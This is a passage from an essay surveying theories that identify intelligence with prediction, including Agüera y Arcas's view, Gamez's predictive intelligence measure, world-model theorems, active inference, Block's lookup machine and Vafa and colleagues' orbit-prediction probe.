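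Many discussions combine predictive processing with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's much broader free-energy principle. Living things must keep conditions such as body temperature within narrow limits. According to Friston, they do so by minimising free energy, which roughly measures how badly an organism's internal model fits what happens to it. The principle is meant to apply even to plants and bacteria, which have no layers of neurons. Free energy reduces to prediction error only under further assumptions, so evidence for or against layered predictions in the cortex would neither establish nor refute the principle. In both theories, an organism can also reduce error by acting on the world, so critics have asked why animals don't stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens.

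Predictive processing could be true even if intelligence is not prediction. If it is true, mouse and human brains both work this way, so the theory does not by itself explain why humans are more intelligent. Anyone who uses it to identify intelligence with prediction must also claim that humans are more intelligent only because they predict further ahead and in more kinds of situations.

### One principle for life, brains and AI

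Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, makes this stronger claim. He asks whether intelligence is merely a side effect of solving prediction or whether the two are equivalent, and he answers that they are equivalent. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. Intelligence is a function, something that a system does. An artificial kidney that does a kidney's work is a kidney, whatever its material, and intelligence is no different.
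2. Life is a form of computation. An organism that copies itself has to follow instructions stored inside it, and on Agüera y Arcas's reading the mathematician John von Neumann showed that this takes a computer.
3. To stay alive, an organism has to predict what will help or harm it. Every living thing is therefore intelligent to some degree.
4. Much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms. Animals that predict one another enter an arms race, which led to the large brains of primates and humans.
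5. Language models learn to predict sequences, as brains do, and this training gave them abilities in many fields.
6. Since only function matters, these models are intelligent too.

The third step depends heavily on the example of a bacterium, which Antikythera's *Survival* describes in detail. The cell is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends. It meets food one molecule at a time, and it can only swim ahead or tumble into a random new direction. It tumbles more often when molecules start arriving less frequently and less often when they start arriving more frequently, so on average it drifts towards food. Agüera y Arcas compares its running count to a batting average in baseball. Hank Aaron hit successfully in 30.5 per cent of his attempts over his career, but his season average rose above 35 per cent in 1959 and had fallen below 25 per cent by the end. To predict how Aaron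 will do tomorrow, a manager needs to average over a period long enough to smooth out luck and short enough to catch a decline. The bacterium faces the same trade-off when it counts past molecules, and its count is useful only as a guide to the next few moments.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues would have disagreed, since their amoeba followed its source without predicting anything. The bacterium "predicts" in the sense that its behaviour works only if the near future resembles the recent past, but a thermostat also predicts by that standard. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that his principle must be "interpreted broadly", but the broader it is, the less it helps distinguish a cat from a thermostat. He can answer that the difference is one of degree, and that even bacteria, unlike thermostats, adjust how they estimate concentration to suit the situation.

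He bases the fifth step on his own surprise. In 2015 his team at Google was building next-word prediction for phone keyboards, and he knew nobody who expected it to lead to general intelligence. In 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, a much larger Google model. He told the Poggio Lab at MIT that it could explain a joke, apply a concept he had just defined, and write short working functions that were not in its training data. He had expected such abilities to need some extra structure, so he took their appearance without it as powerful support for the predictive brain.

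LaMDA is evidence that training on prediction can produce broad abilities, and later models have made that evidence overwhelming. But the ability a system gains may differ from the task used to train it, just as exams make students learn physics although knowing physics isn't the same as passing exams. A language model's success also doesn't show that the brain reached similar abilities by the same route. Agüera y Arcas would return to his first step and ask what test could reveal the missing ingredient. Long Now's essay *Life Intelligence Consciousness* draws the same lesson from Alan Turing, that if intelligence is a matter of function then "imitation is the real thing". Critics who think intelligence requires the right inner process will deny that it is only a matter of function.

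It is also unclear how much of his theory is about prediction. He told the Poggio Lab that a brain predicts several possible futures, depending on what its owner does, and picks the better one. Forecasts alone do not determine which future is better. He takes that standard from evolution, since organisms that did not favour their own survival died out. In *Universal AI as Imitation*, Ortega tries to do without a separate standard. He extends Solomonoff's mixture of programs to whole histories of actions and observations, and his agent acts by sampling from its predictions of the next action. It updates its beliefs only on how the world responds, because if it also updated on its own choice of action, it could mistake a decision for evidence. The agent needs no reward, but its purposes then have to come from the patterns of behaviour that it predicts.

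### The soup of self-copying programs

Agüera y Arcas supports his account of life with an experiment called BFF. His team filled a virtual soup with a few thousand tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The bytes can act as a program in a language of eight instructions for moving along the tape, changing its contents and jumping from place to place. The computer picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end and runs the result, so each tape can rewrite itself or the other. It then separates them, returns them to the soup and repeats the process.

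Almost nothing happens at first. After a few million rounds, programs appear that copy themselves and one another, and they soon fill the soup. These copiers emerged even with mutation set to zero, although the team had expected random mutation to be necessary. A tape that can copy itself spreads by overwriting tapes that can't. Copiers can also combine, and Agüera y Arcas believes these mergers, more than mutation, drove life towards greater complexity.

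BFF supports the second step of his argument better than the third. It shows that something with a function can arise from random code without a designer, but not that the copiers predict anything, since a tape can copy without estimating what will happen next. Agüera y Arcas acknowledged to the Poggio Lab that the theory still needs mathematical work and that the complexity seen in BFF so far is no greater than random selection can produce.

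Jane Goodall of Western Sydney University (not the primatologist) reviewed the book in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?* (2026). In her view, the fundamental case against AI's intelligence is that intelligence is organic and comes from sensing a physical environment. Agüera y Arcas replies that language carries much of what people have learnt through their senses. He concedes that a system crawling through the world like a baby would need far fewer examples to learn about space, so a body is useful, though not essential.

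Goodall also asks whether a kidney or a leaf is intelligent. If intelligence is function, it's hard to see why they wouldn't be. Chen treats this kind of result as a warning, and argues that viruses, bacteria and plants may count as intelligent under definitions that leave out an agent's evaluation of its own state. Agüera y Arcas accepts that bacteria and mushrooms are intelligent. His position is consistent, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of the word. To justify that, his theory needs to explain things about minds that a narrower concept would miss.

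### Measuring intelligence by its predictions

If intelligence is mostly prediction, we should be able to measure it by adding up successful predictions. Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes this, hoping to put humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale, on which one system could be twice as intelligent as another. He thinks rewards are a poor guide to intelligence. Drinking beer in front of the television is rewarding but takes little intelligence, and if two agents have the same plan for moving a heavy rock, only the stronger one gets the reward.

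Gamez gave the formula for a single environment in his earlier paper:

PI = (K/L) · Σ (1 − H(P, I))

The sum runs over all environment states that the agent can tell apart, all internal states, and all future times for which the agent makes a prediction.

- **I** is the set of probabilities with which an internal state, such as a sensor reading, takes its various values.
- **P** is the set of probabilities that the agent predicted for those values.
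- **H(P, I)** is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. To calculate it, take the square root of each probability, add up the squared differences between the two sets, take the square root of the total and divide by √2.
- **K/L** is the length of the predictions after compression divided by their length before. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, so that trivial predictions count for less.

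Suppose a sensor is certain to read "wall". An agent that predicts this with certainty scores 1. An agent that has learnt nothing and gives "wall" and "empty" equal chances scores about 0.46, because its prediction is a Hellinger distance of about 0.54 from the true distribution. Gamez recognises that guessing scores above zero and suggests subtracting what a random guesser would get.

To combine scores from several environments, Gamez adds them and multiplies the sum by the ratio of the environments' joint complexity to the sum of their separate complexities. An agent that scores 10 in each of two nearly identical mazes gets about 10 in total, because a description of both is barely longer than a description of one. In two completely different environments, it would get nearly 20. Gamez calls this total "crystallised intelligence" and its growth rate "fluid intelligence". The 2025 measure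 takes the same approach, adding up accuracy and using Kolmogorov complexity to account for the predictions and the perceived environment.

The word "perceived" is essential because agents in the same place can perceive different things. Gamez imagines a person, a dog and a simple robot in one room. The dog smells things that the person can't, and the robot's ultrasonic sensors give it only a flat set of distances. It would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours, so each agent has to predict only its own future internal states. But senses still affect the score. A person can follow a bouncing ball and predict its path, while the robot registers an object that appears and disappears for no apparent reason. Gamez accepts that systems with richer senses will come out as more intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the rock, because it is unclear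 why eyes should count towards intelligence if muscles should not.

He has tested the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on an agent that predicts time series (data recorded over time). In the 2021 version of the maze, the agent could turn left or right or jump forward, and its four sensors reported what was in its own square and in the squares ahead and to either side. It predicted its next readings from experience, and when it had no relevant experience it treated all possibilities as equally likely. To find the correct probabilities, the program switched off the agent's learning and made it try every movement in every location. It then switched learning back on and recalculated the score as the agent explored. This ran in real time, and the 2025 experiments produced scores for both kinds of agent. These experiments test whether the calculation is practical. They give little reason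 to think that the scores track intelligence, because almost any measure of accuracy would rise as an agent learnt its way around a maze.

Some systems could score highly without seeming intelligent. Gamez's example is a program with a huge number of internal counters that each go up by 1 at every step. It predicts them all perfectly, in any environment. He proposes counting an internal state only to the extent that it is connected to the environment, which could be measured by the information they share. The compression factor may cause a different problem. *Predictability, complexity and learning* points out that Kolmogorov complexity is closer to randomness than to what people usually mean by complexity. An agent could exploit this by adding random digits to the end of every probability it predicts. Its accuracy would hardly change, but its predictions would compress less well, so its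 score would go up.

The measure also does not account for which predictions matter. A doctor who foresees which patient will collapse tonight gets no more credit than for an equally accurate and complex prediction about the wallpaper. An agent that correctly predicts the rewards in the maze but never collects one does not score any lower. Gamez intends this, because he wants to separate understanding an environment from having goals in it. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about what to predict will find this separation too sharp.

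Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) objects to ranking minds along one line. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in combinations unlike those of any familiar mind, and a single total would hide these differences. Agüera y Arcas likewise told Crockett that he does not regard intelligence as a single quantity, so someone can accept the prediction view and still reject Gamez's scale.

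A more recent proposal measures how predictable an agent and its environment are together. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines bi-predictability as

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)],

where S is what the agent observes, A its action and S′ the outcome. H now stands for entropy, the uncertainty of each in bits, and MI for the information that the observation and action together give about the outcome. Take a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent that presses its switch half the time at random. Each of the three quantities has 1 bit of entropy. The lamp's first state and the press together settle its next state, so they give 1 bit of information and P is 1/3. Now take a lamp that switches itself on and off in strict alternation, with no agent. P is 1/2, the highest value the formula allows.

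A high P alone is therefore not a sign of intelligence. It is more useful to split the information into the part that the observation gives alone and the part that the action adds. The action contributes the whole bit in the first case and nothing in the second. This split still does not show whether the agent gained anything by pressing the switch. Chen finds the same gap in definitions based on predictive ability, which explain a great deal but do not adequately connect predictions with behaviour and benefit. His own definition therefore includes the ability to benefit from predictions, which he calls gainability. The agent itself determines what counts as a benefit, and it may value something else above its own welfare.

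## Does acting well require prediction, and is prediction enough?

The definitions so far disagree about how prediction and control are related. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at goals and treat prediction as a means to it. Agüera y Arcas defines it as prediction and expects useful action to follow. If every agent with one ability also had the other, both definitions would pick out the same agents, and the identity claim would describe one ability under two names. There are now good proofs that an agent which succeeds at long and varied goals must contain accurate predictions. The case that accurate prediction is enough for success is much weaker, because the same forecast can justify opposite actions, depending on what the forecaster wants.

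### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that controlling a system requires a model of it. In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, so that nearly the same thing happens every time.

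Suppose a regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. It is not the best regulator, because it could make the outcomes more uniform by always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome. If both responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them is pointless. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to a given state. Conant and Ashby call this fixed pattern of responses a model of the system.

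That is a very weak sense of "model". A paperweight satisfies the theorem because it keeps papers in place in the same way whatever the wind does, although it contains no information about the wind. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) also counts as good, because only the uniformity of the outcome matters. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

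Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that applies more widely. Whenever an agent can keep a system within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates as new input arrives. But the observer chooses the acceptable range, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the paperweight as believing that any wind is possible. Since any successful regulator can be described as having a model in this sense, the description is a poor way to distinguish systems that predict from those that don't.

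One of Conant and Ashby's examples supports a more modest claim, that anticipation improves control even if some control is possible without it. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them all, but one that detects their causes may be able to.

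### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. A world model, in their paper, is a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the present state and the agent's action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can see the environment's state.

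They also assume that the agent is competent. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

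Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a researcher wants to recover this figure from the robot's world model. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. In ten pushes, the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. Each way starts with a different first move, so the researcher can tell from that move which one the robot is attempting.

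When r is 0, a good robot will choose "more than r". As the researcher raises r, that option becomes less likely to succeed. "More than six" still has a 65 per cent chance, but when r reaches 7, the other option, "at most seven", has a 62 per cent chance, so a perfect robot switches to it. It would switch there only if the door opened on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the researcher could narrow this range to about one percentage point. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces the whole world model.

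An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 7.5 percentage points when n is 101, and 0.75 points when n is 10,001. If the agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the error at n = 10,001 is still at most 2.2 points. An agent that sometimes achieves very long goals must therefore contain accurate predictions, even if it usually fails.

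Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Someone with two keys and one try at a lock needs to know which key is more likely to fit, but not whether its chance is 90 per cent or 20. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices, however perfect the agent. This is consistent with the earlier cases of control without prediction, since an amoeba that follows its source or a thermostat that reacts to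 the present temperature has no long sequence of goals. Agents with longer goals can also remain badly wrong about rare events.

The theorem also leaves open whether the agent consults its world model when it decides what to do. The agent's choices contain the information, but so would a giant table that listed the right move for every situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues' result removes one attraction of this view, the hope that an agent could avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. But Brooks could reply that information spread through an agent's habits is not the kind of representation he opposed.

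### Chance, hidden states and unfamiliar goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two alternatives has at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the goals can be simpler, such as having the door open r times in a row or stay shut s times in a row.

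His other extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never finds out where it is. This works because the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It needs to know the door's probability only for its first move, when it chooses which alternative to attempt. The goals concern what actually happens to the door, so the robot can succeed without noticing.

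If the goals instead concern what the robot observes, the result can fail. When everything looks the same to the robot, the best possible agent doesn't need to know anything about the door. Cifuentes suspects that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough. The extension therefore depends on someone outside the agent judging whether it succeeded, and gives less support to the idea that an animal must model the hidden parts of its world to satisfy its own senses.

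In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how many goals a real agent can handle. They consider agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. Any such agent that is imperfect will fall below any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently long goal. It can also do well at a task while being completely wrong about things that don't affect the task.

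This does not refute Richens and colleagues, whose method needs only n well-chosen goals to estimate a probability, but it means the world model may be accurate only in places. Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, an agent with a δ of 0.05 on goals of length 49 has an error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Their test is limited in practice because the examiner must already know the true probability to certify that the agent's behaviour matches it.

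### Observing and intervening

A world model in this sense contains more than ordinary forecasts, because it covers what will happen if the agent acts. For example, suppose a barometer's needle is low on 20 per cent of days, and a storm follows on 80 per cent of those days but on only 10 per cent of the others, so that storms follow on 24 per cent of all days. Someone who sees a low needle should put the probability of a storm at 80 per cent, but someone who pushes the needle down on a randomly chosen day should still put it at 24 per cent. Likewise, pulling the needle up before a storm will not stop it.

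A barometer's needle predicts storms well because low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Moving the needle by hand breaks its connection with the pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm when the needle reads low as P(storm | low), and the probability when someone sets it to low as P(storm | do(low)), where "do" marks an intervention. A system could learn the first probability perfectly from years of weather records in which nobody touched the needle, but still have no basis for working out the second.

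In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) makes the same distinction between passive models, which learn how observations follow one another, and action-conditioned models, which learn how the environment responds to actions. Even an action-conditioned model may not settle every question about causes. Richens and colleagues note that when two features occur together, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one causes the other. Those probabilities are enough for pursuing new goals in a familiar environment, but Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier found that adapting to a wide range of changes in the environment requires a causal model. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure may wrongly expect the pressure to change when someone bends the needle.

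*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that agents learn about causes by interacting with their environment and seeing what their own actions change. Interaction is a good way to learn this, but a learner can also use the results of other people's interventions. A medical student can learn from published drug trials because the researchers intervened by assigning the drug at random. Zhu makes a similar point about language models, whose training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. Predicting such records can teach a system about interventions, so a defender of the prediction view can accept the barometer example and still hold that prediction is enough, given the right data.

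### The same forecast can call for opposite actions

Even a predictor with the right data needs a way to decide which outcomes matter. Suppose a town has two floods in 100 days. One forecaster never warns of a flood and is right on 98 days. Another catches both floods but also gives eight false alarms, and is right on 92 days. Suppose also that a flood the town hasn't prepared for costs 100, and preparing costs 1 each time. The town loses 200 if it follows the first forecaster and 10 if it follows the second, so the second is far more useful despite being right less often.

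A defender can fairly object that counting correct answers is a crude way to judge forecasts. If the first forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of flooding every day, and the second gives 20 per cent on the ten days of the warnings and zero on the rest, their total logarithmic prediction losses are about 14.1 bits and 7.2 bits respectively. By this measure, the second is the better predictor as well as the more useful one, so better prediction does go with better results.

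Now suppose that preparing costs 50 instead of 1. Preparing on all ten days would cost 500, while ignoring the warnings would still cost only 200. The forecasts have not changed, but the town should now ignore the warnings. In general, the town should prepare when the probability of a flood is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the cost of an unprepared flood. This threshold depends only on the two costs, and it is 1 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

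Perhaps a system could predict the actions too. Zhu shows that a policy and a model of consequences can both come from one joint prediction:

p(action, outcome | history) = p(action | history) · p(outcome | history, action).

The first factor on the right works as a policy if the system carries out the action it predicts. But if the system learned from a town whose officials always ignored warnings, it will predict that they do nothing. An engineer could ask for the actions that usually come before good outcomes, but would then have to specify which outcomes are good. Like Ortega's agent, such a system takes its goals either from the behaviour it copies or from whoever specifies the good outcomes.

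### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, is an attempt to explain action without separate goals. An organism can reduce a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing the world. If a man's body "expects" a temperature of 37 degrees and his senses register 36, his brain could revise the expectation, but he would soon die if it kept doing so. According to the theory, the brain gives this expectation such high precision that the sensory signal hardly changes it, so the error remains until he warms himself by shivering or putting on a coat. The expectation plays the same role as the setting on Wiener's thermostat.

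According to the dark-room objection, an animal that only avoided surprise would stay in a dark room and starve. Friston replies that the animal would find starvation surprising, because evolution has given it expectations of being fed, warm and active, and the room violates them.

Some arithmetic shows what this reply involves. When an agent plans, the theory compares the outcomes that it forecasts with those that it has a built-in expectation of experiencing. The mismatch for a plan is

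Σ q(o) · log₂[q(o) / p(o)], summed over the possible outcomes o,

where q is the forecast for the plan and p is the built-in expectation. Suppose that an animal expects to be fed with a probability of 90 per cent and hungry with a probability of 10 per cent. If it stays in the room, it will certainly be hungry, which gives a mismatch of about 3.3 bits. If it goes out, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding food, and the mismatch is only about 0.06 bits, so it goes out. The full theory also favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Curiosity might therefore get the animal out of the room as well, but curiosity alone would not send it towards food.

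If the built-in expectations are swapped, the animal expects to be hungry with a probability of 90 per cent. Staying then gives a mismatch of about 0.15 bits and going out about 2 bits, so the animal stays and starves, although it makes the same forecasts as before. The "expectation" acts as a goal because it determines what the animal pursues. Engineers can translate rewards into expectations of this kind by making better-rewarded outcomes exponentially more probable.

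These expectations also behave unlike ordinary predictions. An animal that has gone hungry for a week has good evidence that it will be hungry tomorrow. A good forecaster would come to expect hunger, but the animal keeps looking for food. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire gives a reason to change the world.

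The reply therefore solves the dark room problem by reintroducing goals as built-in expectations. Defenders of active inference may not mind, because they aim to describe perception and action with one kind of mathematics, and the brain may use one mechanism for both. They can also explain where the expectations came from, since animals with worse ones left fewer descendants. But evolution selected those expectations because they helped animals survive, not because they were accurate forecasts. This is a problem for the view that intelligence is prediction alone, but not for the identity claim, which already includes control.

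### Definitions that combine prediction and control

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, start from predictive processing but hold that "prediction alone is not sufficient". In their view, biological intelligence is adaptive control, in which an organism uses accurate predictions to keep itself going in changing surroundings. Accuracy here combines trueness, which is how well a prediction matches the world, with precision, which is how specific it is. "It will rain this year" is true in most places but useless for planning a picnic, while "it will rain at 3.07 this afternoon" is precise but probably false.

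Accurate predictions must also transfer to new situations, through a process Poth and colleagues call re-concretisation. A crow in a forest hides its food under leaves so that other crows won't steal it. If it moves to a riverbed, it has to recognise that the same abstract goal applies there and find a new way to achieve it, perhaps using the bank and some straw. The crow may also need to reinterpret the goal itself. When food is plentiful in summer, theft becomes rarer and hiding food is less urgent, although the crow may still need a store for the winter.

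Poth and colleagues think that this process separates living things from AI. Organisms have bodies that constantly interact with their surroundings, while the AI systems discussed in the paper learn from fixed data, produce an output and then do nothing. One example is AlexNet, an image classifier that sometimes used the blurred background of a photograph, instead of the animal, to tell animals from other objects. The contrast was reasonable for AlexNet but is much weaker for current AI agents, which use tools, observe the results and revise their plans. Developers also train these agents through interaction. The agents therefore get feedback, though they still differ from organisms in other ways, such as not having to find food.

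Chen's definition of intelligence, which he calls the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, combines accurate prediction with gainability, the ability to benefit from it. He also divides predictive ability into spontaneous and reactive prediction, and uses these together with gainability to explain creativity, learning and planning. His definition does not include having a living body.

Gamez's measure counts only predictions, so Chen's objection that purely predictive definitions neglect benefit applies to it. Although one could argue that predictions are enough because better predictors usually achieve more of their goals, the flood example supports Chen's objection. Two officials could receive identical forecasts, know all the costs and still differ in whether they work out the right threshold and act on it. The official who does nothing has predicted equally well but seems less intelligent.

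Benefiting from predictions also depends on money, tools and luck. Legg and Hutter avoid counting these as intelligence by testing every policy in the same environments. Chen partly avoids this by comparing humans with AI agents that have similar access to perception and movement, so that an AI is not judged less intelligent for lacking a body.

Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction alone is not enough for intelligence, and their argument does not depend on bodies or benefits. They collect five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and several from psychology, and identify four abilities that together satisfy all of them: motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, because a system that only predicts does not rank states as better or worse.

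Ma and Narayanan add that prediction is the only one of the four abilities that does not require grounding, meaning consistent, causal links between a system's symbols and things outside those symbols. A language model can predict the word "hot" from patterns in text, but an agent that must avoid being burnt needs some connection between the word and heat. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, since the things outside the symbols could be files, websites or the rules of a simulation. Their example is a language model with a memory and tools that has to earn a certain amount of money online. They regard an organism's struggle to survive as just a very hard goal in a very complicated environment, whereas Poth and colleagues treat it as a basic difference between organisms and machines.

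Ma and Narayanan's argument has two weaknesses. First, they show that the four abilities are enough to satisfy the definitions, but to conclude that grounding is necessary they also need to show that no other set of abilities would do. Second, their five definitions all mention goals, learning or dealing with an environment. If they had included Agüera y Arcas's or Gamez's definition, prediction alone would have satisfied at least one. Their result is good evidence that the prediction view departs from how psychologists and many AI researchers use the word "intelligence", but people who hold that view already accept this and think the departure is worthwhile.

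Their own account stays close to the identity claim. They use "motivation" to mean ranking states by how well they serve a goal, and a human sets the goals of their imagined agent. They regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait that intelligence does not require, and say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Poth and colleagues give their crow more freedom. It can reconsider whether hiding food is worth the trouble, but it does so in order to survive, and it never questions that goal.

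## Can a system predict well without understanding?

None of the definitions so far includes understanding as a separate requirement. They rest on the assumption that a system that predicts and acts well enough either already understands or doesn't need to. The philosopher Ned Block challenged this kind of assumption in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining a machine that talks sensibly but understands nothing.

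### A machine that looks up its replies

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

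This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who seems to be a chess genius when he plays two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent, and excludes only certain processes, such as looking up replies that someone else wrote.

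Anyone who measures prediction and control purely by results has to call Block's machine intelligent in conversation, because it always achieves the goal of replying sensibly. But someone who treats prediction as a process inside the system, as predictive processing does, can agree with Block that the machine is not intelligent, since nothing in it makes a forecast.

Block's other example is harder for people who identify intelligence with prediction. In it, a computer works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in your body. The computer only predicts, and Block thinks it would not be intelligent either, though he is more cautious about this case. Many people would reply that such a complete simulation of a person would include the person's thinking.

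*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, accepts that the lookup machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals this. If so, a better test of behaviour might still be enough. Block tried to rule this out by extending the table to a robot. A being's senses could deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable response to every sequence of sights and sounds.

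Nobody could build any of this. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing a single reply to each remark in a branching tree takes far less tape, but if the interrogator types half of the sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

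Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a single coherent counterexample, even an impractical one, refutes such a claim. His argument therefore works against anyone who identifies intelligence with successful behaviour, but it is much weaker against someone who treats successful behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A system that fits in a data centre and still copes with remarks that nobody foresaw can't be using Block's table, so it must have some way of producing far more replies than it could store. Block himself warns that this evidence can be weak. People get bored, ramble and misread questions, so a machine with a modest store of replies and a few conversational tricks might do as well as most of them. Long and difficult tasks are therefore better evidence than small talk.

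The obvious fix is to add efficiency to the definition. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition concedes his point, because they are judging the process as well as the behaviour. This would be a real concession for Legg and Hutter, who deliberately leave computation out of their measure. Someone who identifies intelligence with prediction and control under limited resources would concede very little, because their definition already takes efficiency into account.

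### The network that predicted orbits

Real networks do not look up whole conversations, but they might still predict well by some method that involves no grasp of what produces the data. The history of astronomy has a famous case of the difference. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton found the force behind the ellipses,

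F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, about which Kepler's ellipses imply nothing.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would learn the mechanics that Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions of planets. It was about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and its predictions were excellent.

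They then gave the network a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and studied how it filled in the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend examples in one way instead of another. A physics student who learns the force at a few distances will assume it follows an inverse-square law at other distances. If the network had an inner model like Newton's, it should have extended the examples in the same way.

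The network did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind its force estimates using symbolic regression, a method that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The resulting formula was nonsensical, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used. The training did not require a law of force, because a planet's past positions determine its ellipse, and the ellipse determines its future positions. A network can therefore predict orbits well by fitting curves.

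The experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction of one kind of data doesn't guarantee a grasp of the mechanism behind it, so a low prediction loss alone is weak grounds for inferring understanding. But a defender of the prediction view can point out that the test was itself a prediction task, and that the network, which failed to predict forces, was a narrower predictor than Newton. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on such probes did better when trained further on new tasks that depend on the same underlying model. This finding helps both sides, because it gives understanding a practical meaning but also suggests that what people call understanding might just be prediction that carries over to unfamiliar questions.

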